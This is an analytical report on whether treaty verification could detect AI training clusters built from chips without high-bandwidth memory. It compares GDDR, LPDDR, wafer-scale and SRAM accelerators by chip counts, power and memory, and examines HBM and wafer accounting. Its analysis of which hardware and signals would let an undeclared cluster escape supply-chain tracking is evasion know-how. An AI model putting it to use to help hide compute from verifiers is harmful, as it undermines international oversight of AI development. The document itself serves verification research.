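# Detecting AI training clusters built without high-bandwidth memory

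## What does high-bandwidth memory do for verification, and what is lost without it?

An AI training cluster is a large group of specialized chips that work together to adjust the numbers inside one AI model until the model performs well. Many proposals for an international agreement on AI would control these chips, because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Any such agreement needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in nearly every leading AI chip, seems convenient to count because three companies make almost all of it. But chips with other kinds of memory can also train AI models, though not as well. A count of HBM would miss a cluster of such chips entirely, so verifiers would need other ways to detect it.

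### The accelerator and its memory

The chips, called AI accelerators, each combine one or more processor dies (single pieces of silicon circuitry) with memory for the data in use and links to other accelerators. The processor has many simple arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel. One multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

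Arithmetic units are only useful while data reaches them. During training, an accelerator repeatedly reads the model's parameters and intermediate results from memory, multiplies large matrices, and writes the results back. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) lists the Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator, as having 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory that delivers 3 terabytes a second. The chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. It must therefore perform about 330 operations for each byte delivered to stay busy, according to this report's own illustrative calculation.

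Matrix multiplication can meet that demand. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, while the two inputs and the product together occupy 6n² bytes at two bytes per number. That is n/3 operations per byte if each byte crosses the memory channel only once, so n has to reach about 1,000 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With memory half as fast, n has to double. Training works largely with big matrices, so it tolerates slower memory better than a chatbot generating text, which requires the chip to reread the whole model for every new fragment. This helps make training without HBM possible, but it is still awkward, partly because other steps, such as updating the parameters, do only a few operations per byte and slow memory delays them directly.

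Engineers call the gap between processor speed and memory speed the "memory wall", a term that AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) traces to William Wulf and Sally McKee in 1994. HBM is the industry's main answer to it. The manufacturer stacks eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, on top of a base die and joins them with tiny vertical connections through the silicon. The stack is fast because its connection to the processor is wide. According to Patel and colleagues, one recent stack has more than a thousand wires running to the processor, too many for a circuit board to carry. So the processor and its stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, inside a single package. Assembling them this way is called advanced packaging, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most leading AI processors, calls its version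 CoWoS.

There are four main alternatives.

- SRAM is very fast memory built into the processor die itself, where it takes up a lot of area per bit; *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) recounts how the chip companies Cerebras and Groq filled whole chips with it, only for language models to outgrow the space.
- GDDR is the memory of graphics cards, mounted outside the processor package, and USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), an official US reference, describes HBM's bandwidth as often several times greater.
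- LPDDR is the low-power memory of phones and laptops, which offers capacity more readily than speed.
- Directly bonded DRAM is memory that the manufacturer fixes straight onto the processor, so that the connections are short and numerous without an interposer.

An accelerator that relies on any of these can be called HBM-free. Patel and colleagues judge such designs "sub-optimal". A cluster built from them would probably need more chips for the same work, but a government that wanted to avoid detection might accept that.

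### Why inspectors would watch HBM

SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States hold 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. HBM is hard to make, which helps keep production concentrated. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each layer of an eight-layer stack bonds correctly 99% of the time, only about 92% of stacks survive. One South Korean toolmaker, Hanmi, had a near monopoly on the bonding machines in current use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale.

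HBM also has few uses outside AI. It first appeared in 2015 in a graphics processor for video games, but it soon moved into data-center chips, and nearly all of it now goes into AI accelerators. An inspector who finds a large unexplained shipment of HBM therefore has fairly few possible uses to consider. A leading-edge processor wafer, by contrast, may be meant for phones.

Most usefully for a verifier, a count of memory stacks can be converted into a count of chips. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before US export restrictions took effect, and estimates that these would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, which use eight stacks each. An inspector could do the same calculation. If producers' records showed 80,000 stacks that no one could account for, those stacks could equip at most 10,000 accelerators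 at eight per chip. Comparing what factories produced with what the verifier can locate is called a material balance, a method also used in nuclear safeguards.

Even for ordinary clusters, the HBM count is weak on stockpiled stacks, because those stacks left the factory before any treaty inspector could have recorded them. Chinese producers outside the big three are also expanding, and Patel and colleagues describe a trade in stacks recovered from finished chips. HBM records would be good evidence of new production but rather poorer evidence of existing stacks.

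### A draft agreement as the example

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and the coalition would monitor them.

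Article VI, one of its two most relevant articles here, would have a technical body monitor new AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging, sale and installation. The text lists the fabrication of HBM alongside that of logic chips. Any factory the body cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The commentary suggests starting with HBM, processor dies and the steps that follow them, together with key inputs such as the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It also suggests that inspectors could distinguish a current AI chip from, say, a smartphone chip by its large HBM capacity and its specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. An HBM-free accelerator has only the specialized circuits.

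Article V would give each party 120 days to bring every "covered chip cluster" into a facility declared to the technical body and to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. Each party would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A data center that its owner has reported in this way is a declared site, and one that nobody has reported is an undeclared site. Inspectors can count and measure at a declared site, but they have to find an undeclared site first.

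The draft defines a covered cluster by its computing speed, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single H100, 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format FP16. The format matters because the same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. The draft therefore adds a second measure, speed multiplied by the number of bits, which is about the same for a chip in either format. Any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents must be registered if the chips are in one place, work together over a network, or share more than 25 gigabits a second of bandwidth between machines.

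Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in an 8-bit format at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the 16-chip threshold by accident. They acknowledge that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and they call all their numbers guesses that need further study.

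No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for the one they propose does not exist yet. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two governments would begin talks. In late November they reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, still treats verification between the two countries as a possibility to explore.

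### The memory amendment and its two wordings

The first version of the draft had no memory test, which left a gap. A developer could split a training run among many nodes, small groups of chips each below 16 H100-equivalents, that train separately and occasionally exchange updates over the internet. The draft forbade this, but the ban is hard to enforce when no node looks suspicious by itself. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated the method and found that two nodes of 16 H100s, costing about $1.6 million in all, could pass 10^24 FLOP within the model's limit of about two years.

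Memory limits the method because, in its simplest form, every node must hold a complete copy of the model. This makes older chips attractive, since they have more memory relative to their speed. Fifty Nvidia A100s together reach only 15.76 H100-equivalents but carry 4,000 GB of memory. In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either limit is now covered. Only sixteen A100s fit under the new limit, which by simple division leaves a node with about five H100-equivalents of speed. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change nearly doubles the evader's costs and multiplies the number of nodes by five.

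The amended definition limits "accelerator memory", but MIRI's explanation of it refers to "high-bandwidth memory". The two phrases are equivalent for every chip in Rahman's simulations, all of which are data-center models from Nvidia, Google and Huawei, and this may be why nobody reconciled them. They give different results for accelerators without HBM. For example, a hypothetical node of forty accelerators, each with 48 GB of GDDR and a quarter of an H100's speed, has 1,920 GB of accelerator memory and must be registered under the definition as written. Under MIRI's explanation, it would not have to be registered, because it has no HBM and only ten H100-equivalents of speed.

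The broad reading seems better. It follows the operative text and serves the amendment's purpose, since a copy of a model takes up the same space in GDDR as in HBM. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, also takes the limit to mean total accelerator memory, with no restriction on the memory of ordinary processors. An annex to the agreement would still have to settle how to treat designs in which an accelerator and an ordinary processor share one pool of LPDDR. The wording hardly matters for SRAM chips, because it would take about 2,560 chips with half a gigabyte of SRAM each (again an invented figure) to reach 1,280 GB, and the limit on speed would normally apply long before that.

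The wording also doesn't matter for a large cluster in one place, because ten thousand H100-equivalents exceed the speed limit by a factor of 625, whatever memory the chips use. Scher and colleagues chose speed as the main measure because they think it matters more in training than other chip properties, including HBM.

### Covered by the rule, absent from the records

A rule on computing speed can thus require a party to declare an HBM-free cluster, but it doesn't help detect one that the party leaves undeclared. The HBM balance described earlier would show every stack accounted for, even if 10,000 undeclared HBM-free accelerators were running.

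The damage goes beyond one set of records. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend that states rely on several verification layers, largely independent ways of checking compliance, so that one can make up for the failure of another. They outline six, ranging from security features inside chips to programs for whistleblowers. Independence is what gives such a scheme its strength, and inspections of HBM factories and of advanced-packaging plants are less independent than they look. An accelerator with GDDR or LPDDR can do without both. (Directly bonded DRAM is a partial exception, since the bonding is itself a specialized step that inspectors could watch.)

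Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip is tracked from the factory, verifiers need to search for hidden facilities only once, when the agreement begins. They also find that this search is the hardest part of verification and gets harder as facilities shrink. Their case for tracking relies on four concentrated industries: HBM, advanced packaging, leading-edge processors and the lithography machines used to make those processors. Accelerators built without HBM can also avoid advanced packaging, which would leave only the last two to track. If processor records alone are not enough, verifiers will have to keep searching for hidden facilities for as long as new chips are being made.

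No published study appears to have tested how well the remaining evidence, taken together, would detect an HBM-free cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis. The closest is Parshall's detailed study of whether electricity data could expose hidden groups of accelerators in the United States, but it considers H100s, which use HBM, and covers the power grid rather than the supply chain. No hidden HBM-free training cluster seems to be publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since an owner would try to keep one secret.

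## How much larger would a training cluster without HBM be?

A cluster without HBM would probably need two to six times as many chips as one built from H100s, unless it used wafer-scale processors, in which case it would need far fewer, but enormous, chips. It would also need more silicon and electricity. This matters to a verifier because a larger cluster is easier to detect from factory records, network purchases and satellite images. The estimates below are for one example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 120 days (the "reference run"). Calculations without a cited source are this report's own.

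### The reference run on H100s

There are about 10.4 million seconds in 120 days, so the cluster has to perform about 9.6 × 10^18 useful operations per second. No accelerator keeps up its rated speed for months, because it spends time waiting for memory, for other chips and for repairs. The share of the rated speed that goes into useful training work is called utilization. The number of chips follows from it:

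chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × rated speed per chip × utilization)

Large training runs on H100s commonly achieve 30% to 50% of the chips' rated throughput. An H100 is rated at 989 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second, so at 40% utilization it does about 396 teraFLOP of useful work per second, and the run needs about 24,000 H100s. It would need about 20,000 at 50% utilization and about 33,000 at 30%.

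The reference cluster is medium-sized by current standards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies xAI's Colossus as the leading system of March 2025, with 200,000 chips, about eight times as many as the reference cluster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the reference cluster would be about 0.15% of the total.

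A chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1,979 teraFLOP per second, whereas the draft treaty uses the 16-bit speed. The speeds below are for 16-bit numbers unless stated otherwise. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could need about half as many chips, but that is true of both H100s and most of their rivals, so the multiples would change little.

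Advertised speeds also need to be corrected for sparsity. Chips can skip multiplications by zero, and makers often count the skipped operations in the speeds they advertise. Ordinary training has few multiplications that a chip can skip, so the calculations here use "dense" speeds, which exclude skipped operations.

### Graphics cards with GDDR

The best-documented option without HBM is a workstation graphics card, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia's specification lists 96 GB of GDDR7, a dense speed of 503.8 teraFLOP per second and a maximum power of 600 watts. The card is slightly more than half as fast as an H100, so the run would need 48,000 cards at the same 40% utilization.

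Utilization would probably be lower, though. The specification lists only PCI Express, the general-purpose connection inside ordinary computers, for moving data on and off the card. H100s in the same server usually have much faster dedicated links to each other. Assuming 30% utilization, the run needs about 64,000 cards, with 96,000 needed at 20% and 48,000 at 40%.

Slow memory isn't the reason this cluster is larger. The card's memory delivers 1,792 GB per second, so the card has to perform about 280 operations per byte to stay busy. The H100 has to perform about 295 if its memory bandwidth is taken as 3.35 TB per second; the earlier figure of 330 used a rounded 3 TB. The GDDR card therefore has slightly more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed than the H100, and matrices large enough to keep an H100 busy would keep the card busy too. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, writes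 that training tolerates slower memory because thousands of tokens (fragments of text) pass through the same parameters at once. HBM's greatest advantage is in generating text, which a training cluster would not have to do.

The card also comes in a 300-watt version, the Max-Q, which reaches 438.9 teraFLOP per second. At 30% utilization, the run would need about 73,000 of these, drawing 22 megawatts (MW) in total. The 600-watt cards would draw 38 MW and the H100s about 17 MW. A developer could therefore avoid HBM with only about 30% more chip power than the H100s need, which weakens any detection method that relies on electricity use alone.

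Older cards are much less attractive. A cluster would need about 88,000 RTX 6000 Ada cards, from the previous generation, or about 208,000 RTX A6000 cards, from the generation before that. But Samsung made the A6000's processor on an 8-nanometer process, which is outside the leading-edge class whose wafers a verifier would most want to count.

### An accelerator with LPDDR

Intel's Crescent Island is a data-center card with 160 GB of LPDDR5X and a 350-watt limit. TechSpot (2026) reports that other manufacturers could fit it with up to 480 GB. Tom's Hardware notes that the design needs neither HBM nor scarce advanced packaging capacity. Intel emphasizes efficiency over raw speed.

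The dense arithmetic speed of Intel's chip is not available, so the LPDDR row in the table below uses the speed of a chip of similar class. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close* gives a tentative 420 teraFLOP per second with sparsity for the RTX Pro 4500, a card with a 378 mm² die. Halving that to get a dense figure gives 210 teraFLOP per second. A cluster of LPDDR accelerators of that speed would need about 153,000 chips at 30% utilization. If Intel's chip is twice as fast, the count would be half as large, so this row describes a plausible mid-sized chip and is a poor guide to Intel's product in particular.

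Bandwidth again looks adequate for large matrices. TechSpot expects Crescent Island to have a memory bandwidth of about 684 GB per second, far less than that of a chip with HBM. At that bandwidth, a processor running at 210 teraFLOP per second would need to perform only about 310 operations per byte transferred to avoid waiting for data.

### A processor the size of a wafer

Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of processors. Cerebras, an American company, leaves most of the wafer in one piece and spreads SRAM among its cores. Cerebras (2024) advertises the current version, the WSE-3, at 125 petaFLOP per second. But xpu.pub (2024), a site that covers processors, notes that this figure includes a tenfold allowance for sparsity. Without that allowance, the figure is 12.5 petaFLOP per second.

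A second estimate of the wafer's speed is slightly higher. Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* reports 7.5 petaFLOP per second for the previous wafer, and Data Center Knowledge's *Cerebras Introduces ‘World’s Fastest AI Chip’ and New AI Server* quotes the company as saying that the new system is twice as fast at the same power, which implies 15 petaFLOP per second. At 40% utilization, the run needs about 1,600 wafers at this speed, or about 1,900 at the earlier, lower estimate. The advertised speed would imply only about 190.

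Another of the company's claims provides a check on the utilization. According to heise online's *For super AI supercomputers*, Cerebras says 2,048 of its systems could train the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in one day. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If Cerebras meant Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, the job takes 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so each wafer would do about 4.7 petaFLOP of useful work per second. That is 38% of the lower speed, close to the utilization assumed here, but the one-day figure is the seller's projection rather than a measurement.

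The largest cluster Cerebras advertises has 2,048 systems, which would be just about enough for the reference run. Heise online puts the price of the previous system at around $2.5 million, and Data Center Knowledge says the new one costs the same, so 1,900 systems would cost nearly $5 billion. The H100s would cost under $800 million at the price Scher and colleagues gave.

### Small chips that rely on SRAM

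Groq, whose technology Nvidia obtained in a $20 billion deal in December 2025, builds ordinary-sized chips that keep their working data in SRAM. Nvidia says each chip of the newest version, the Groq 3, has 500 megabytes (MB) of SRAM, and a tray of eight performs 9.6 petaFLOP per second on 8-bit numbers. That is 1,200 teraFLOP per second per chip, or perhaps 600 on 16-bit numbers if speed halves, as it usually does.

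Nobody appears to have published a large training run on such chips, so any utilization figure is a guess. At 30% utilization, the run would need about 54,000 chips. Across the plausible range of 10% to 40%, it would need from 161,000 down to 40,000. The chip's memory is very fast, supplying 150 terabytes per second, or one byte for every four 16-bit operations, but its small capacity is a problem.

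### The clusters compared

The table shows the cluster needed for the reference run with each type of hardware. Die area includes only working processors. Network endpoints are where chips or servers connect to the network that links the cluster. For cards in servers, the lower figure is based on one endpoint for every eight cards and the higher figure on one per card.

| Hardware | Assumed utilization (range) | Chips (range) | Total die area | Network endpoints | Chip power |
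|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, with HBM | 40% (30–50%) | 24,000 (20,000–33,000) | 20 m² | 3,000–24,000 | 17 MW |
| RTX PRO 6000, GDDR | 30% (20–40%) | 64,000 (48,000–96,000) | 48 m² | 8,000–64,000 | 38 MW |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, GDDR | 30% (20–40%) | 73,000 (55,000–110,000) | 55 m² | 9,000–73,000 | 22 MW |
| LPDDR stand-in | 30% (20–40%) | 153,000 (115,000–230,000) | 58 m² | 19,000–153,000 | 54 MW |
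| WSE-3, wafer-scale SRAM | 40% (30–50%) | 1,900 (1,500–2,600) | 90 m² | 1,900 | 44 MW |
| Groq 3, small SRAM chip | 30% (10–40%) | 54,000 (40,000–161,000) | up to 46 m² | 54,000 | 32 MW |

Several entries are less certain than they look. The H100 row uses the commonly quoted die area of 814 mm² and power of 700 watts. Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI* puts the WSE-3 at 57 times the area of the largest graphics processor, which gives about 46,000 mm² if that processor is the H100. The WSE-3 power is for a whole system, including cooling, and uses the 23,000-watt maximum Gwennap reports for the previous model. The Groq 3 area is an upper limit of 858 mm², the largest die a lithography machine can normally print. Its power is 600 watts per chip, one analyst's figure that More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* could not confirm.

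A site would also draw much more power than its chips alone. Colossus needed about 300 MW for its 200,000 chips, or about 1,500 watts per chip, about twice the rating of an H100.

The signals don't all grow together. Wafer-scale processors need the fewest network endpoints of any design here but more than four times as much silicon as the H100s, so a cluster of them would be the hardest to notice in network purchases and the easiest to notice in wafer records. A cluster of Max-Q cards would need three times as many chips but only slightly more power. Small SRAM chips need an especially dense network because each one acts as both processor and router, according to ServeTheHome (2026). A verifier who watched only one of these quantities could easily miss a cluster that would be conspicuous in another.

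Comparing against the H100 also makes the alternatives look better than they would against newer HBM chips. The H100 dates from 2022, while the GDDR card and the Groq 3 are recent products. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers rose by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025, so a developer with access to the newest HBM chips would need far fewer than 24,000. How much larger a cluster without HBM would be therefore depends on which HBM chips the developer could otherwise get.

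The table leaves out DRAM bonded directly to the processor, whose specialized manufacture inspectors could watch in any case.

### When memory capacity sets the size

The calculation so far has assumed that the model fits in memory. Training needs much more memory than running a finished model because the cluster has to store more than the parameters. In a common method, each parameter takes 2 bytes and its gradient (the direction in which training should adjust it) takes another 2. The optimizer, which makes the adjustments, keeps 12 bytes of higher-precision records per parameter. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, plus the memory needed for the calculation's intermediate results.

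A trillion-parameter model therefore has 16 terabytes (TB) of training state. A trillion parameters is about the right size for the reference run, because 10^26 FLOP would train a model of about 0.9 trillion parameters, assuming six operations per parameter per token and the well-known rule of thumb of around 20 training tokens per parameter.

To hold 16 TB of state, a cluster needs 200 chips with 80 GB each, or 500 with 32 GB. With 230 MB per chip, approximately the capacity of the first Groq chip, it needs about 70,000. Each chip can hold part of the state, so a cluster needs extra chips for memory only if the chips required for the arithmetic can't together hold one copy.

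| Hardware | Memory per chip | Chips to hold 16 TB | Chips the arithmetic requires | Largest model the cluster could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 200 | 24,000 | 120 trillion parameters |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 167 | 64,000 | 380 trillion |
| LPDDR stand-in | 160 GB | 100 | 153,000 | 1,500 trillion |
| WSE-3, on-wafer memory only | 44 GB | 364 | 1,900 | 5.3 trillion |
| Groq 3, SRAM only | 0.5 GB | 32,000 | 54,000 | 1.7 trillion |

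Memory capacity does not affect the size of a GDDR or LPDDR cluster. The 64,000 graphics cards would have about three times as much total memory as the 24,000 H100s. The cluster would need that many cards only because each does less arithmetic than an H100.

For the Groq 3, arithmetic and memory require similar numbers of chips. Arithmetic still sets the cluster's size for a trillion-parameter model, but a cluster of that size has little memory left for intermediate results. It can hold only one copy of the model, so all the chips have to work as one machine. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that a 31-billion-parameter model needs about 62 of these chips to answer questions, at one byte per parameter. Training the same model at 16 bytes per parameter would take about 992 chips, or nearly four racks.

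The older 230 MB chip would be a worse choice. The developer would need 70,000 of them to have enough memory. With that many, each would have to sustain only 139 teraFLOP of useful work per second to finish on time, and any speed beyond that would be wasted.

Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They need more memory relative to arithmetic, because the memory has to hold every parameter while the arithmetic depends only on those in use. Vladimir Nesov guesses, in a LessWrong reply under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time, an eighth of the total. If so, the total would be 3.6 trillion and the training state 58 TB. Holding that state would take 115,000 Groq 3 chips, twice what the arithmetic requires, but it would still fit comfortably on the graphics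 cards.

### What external memory changes

Cerebras avoids the capacity limit by keeping the parameters off the wafer. Its MemoryX servers hold them in ordinary DRAM and send them to the wafers one layer at a time. Each wafer then needs room only for the layer in use and its intermediate results. Wccftech lists MemoryX configurations of 1.5 TB, 12 TB and up to 1,200 TB. The largest could hold the 16 TB of training state 75 times over.

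The minimum of 364 wafers then no longer applies. In principle, a single wafer could train the trillion-parameter model, though it would take more than 600 years. The reference run needs 1,900 wafers solely because of the amount of arithmetic involved.

This arrangement requires a lot of network traffic. During each update, every wafer receives the parameters twice, once for the forward calculation and once for the backward one, and then sends back a gradient for each parameter. At 2 bytes per number, that is 6 TB per wafer for a trillion parameters. An update covering 16 million tokens would take about 10 seconds, so every wafer would exchange roughly 600 GB a second with the memory servers. Doubling the number of tokens per update would halve that rate. External memory therefore gives a verifier more network equipment to look for, but memory purchase records would help little, because data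 centers of all kinds buy ordinary DRAM.

A Groq 3 cluster could also be smaller if it stored data in DRAM. Nvidia lists up to 384 GB of added DRAM per eight-chip tray, including the host processor's memory, so 42 trays would be enough to hold the 16 TB. But the chips would then have to fetch data from memory far slower than their SRAM, which would probably lower their utilization.

### Which of these chips have trained large models?

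Chips with HBM have dominated large-scale training. Pilz and colleagues identify Nvidia's V100, A100 and H100 as the successive leaders in AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, and all three use HBM. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so it can hardly rule out exceptions.

Of the HBM-free families here, only wafer-scale processors are marketed mainly for training. Cerebras calls the WSE-3 "purpose built" for the largest models. It has trained models on earlier wafers, including Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters that it released in 2023. The largest took around 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about 1/5,000 of the compute of the reference run. According to xpu.pub, as of 2024 Cerebras had published no results on MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test. It seems quite likely that a state could build a large training cluster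 from these systems, but there is little independent evidence of how well it would run.

Nvidia markets its GDDR workstation cards for 3D work, content creation and AI in general, not specifically for training or running models. No frontier model is publicly known to have been trained on a large cluster of them. Nvidia had planned a closer substitute, the Rubin CPX, a data-center chip with GDDR7 for reading long prompts. Peake notes that reading a prompt involves the same kind of large matrix multiplications as training. But Tom's Hardware reports that the Groq deal led Nvidia to drop the CPX from its roadmap, so the product of most concern to a verifier may never reach the market.

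Intel and Nvidia market the other two designs for inference, the running of finished models. Intel (2026) presents Crescent Island as a chip for efficient inference, and TechSpot expects it to be available in 2027. The Groq 3 is already in production, but Nvidia offers its HBM-equipped Rubin chips for training instead.

The label "inference" describes a chip's market and the software that comes with it, so it is weak evidence that the chip can't be used for training. Training repeats many of the same matrix multiplications, with extra steps to compute the gradients. A government with good engineers could write the missing software, though this would take time and the chips would run at lower utilization. The physical obstacles, shown in the tables, are slow arithmetic, small memories and weak links between chips. They mean that a training cluster of LPDDR chips would have to be large, and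 they may well rule out training on small SRAM chips.

### Is 10^26 FLOP the right size?

The reference run uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set for a frontier model. But recent evidence suggests that a developer can now build a very capable model with less compute.

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave figures on the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid improvement in algorithms. He also thinks a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese account of the release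 (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said some of the models took considerably less, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company has recommended a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

Nesov suspects that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that used more than 10^26, and estimates that the Opus 4 models used about 25,000 H100s' worth of computation, almost exactly that of the reference cluster. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that 10^26 is a sensible size for a run near the frontier of 2026, though a poor choice for the smallest run worth catching. backslashN says the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first, and calls the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on verifying computation.

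A run of 10^25 FLOP over the same 120 days would need a tenth of the hardware: about 2,400 H100s, 6,400 GDDR cards or 190 wafers. The GDDR cards would draw less than 4 MW. At 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft would prohibit training, 640 of these cards would be enough.

Small SRAM chips scale down less well. By the rule of thumb above, the best model size falls only with the square root of the computation, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would still train a model of about 290 billion parameters, with 4.6 TB of training state. A Groq 3 cluster would need about 5,400 chips to do the arithmetic but 9,200 to hold the training state. Below roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP, memory determines the size of such a cluster unless it uses external DRAM.

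Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use so much of it for experiments and for generating training data. A secret project that had to discover its own methods would need far more computation than its final run uses, and the larger cluster or extra time this required would favor the verifier. A project that could copy published methods would need less computation, so the smaller numbers are probably more realistic for it.

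## Would counting leading-edge logic wafers reveal the missing chips?

Counting wafers probably wouldn't reveal the missing chips. A cluster without HBM still needs processors, and very few foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) can produce advanced ones. But the wafers needed for the reference run would be too few to detect in any estimate of total output. Records of each chip design are much more useful, as long as the verifier can trust the foundry that keeps them.

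### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors use the material balance to check that nobody has removed uranium or plutonium from a civilian plant. The operator periodically measures everything on hand, and the inspectors calculate what is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements, any result above zero would mean a loss. In practice, measurement errors make the result vary around zero even when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, inspectors who tolerate a false alarm 5% of the time will investigate any result above about 1.6σ. A real loss has to be about 3.3σ to cross that line 95% of the time.

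This is a serious weakness at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, σ is 80 kg and the smallest loss that inspectors would reliably detect is about 260 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. Where the material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, they simply count them.

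Wafers are separate items too, but a verifier cares about working processors, and the number of those depends on yield:

expected good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

unexplained remainder = expected good dies − dies in declared chips − dies in declared stocks

Yield falls as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a typical range of 50% to 85% for advanced processes. An inspector who knew only the wafer count and that range could misjudge the number of good dies by a large fraction.

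### How much advanced logic goes into AI

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM (by value) and of its CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. Most of the other logic wafers went into products such as smartphones, PCs and networking chips. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than those four companies combined.

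These estimates come from company accounts because outsiders can't see the factories' records. Epoch AI estimates the total supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's published revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up for other foundries on the assumption that TSMC has about 90% of the capacity. For the AI designers' share, it estimates how many chips each company sold, adds unsold inventory, and converts the chips into wafers using die sizes and yields. It also allows for the weeks between finishing a wafer and selling the chip. A simulation repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

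The answer depends noticeably on those inputs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives the logic share as about 11%, and the methodology page gives about 10%. The 12% estimate assumed a 16-week delay between wafer and sale, while the methodology uses 10 weeks. All three figures support the same broad conclusion, but the gap between 10% and 12% is about 77,000 wafers a year, based on a 2025 world total of 3.8 million wafers, the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

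Everything the four companies did not use falls into a row called "Other". Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists what that row can contain: chips by designers Epoch doesn't track (including Apple, Huawei and Groq), idle capacity, stocks held by business partners, and errors in the model. An undeclared accelerator would also end up there, because the method starts from known sales.

For HBM, this remainder rose to 36% of supply, or about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, which fits the Chinese stockpiling described earlier. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December. But the reference run's 24,000 H100s, with five stacks each, would need only 120,000 stacks, so the purchases that showed up in the remainder were nearly 60 times larger.

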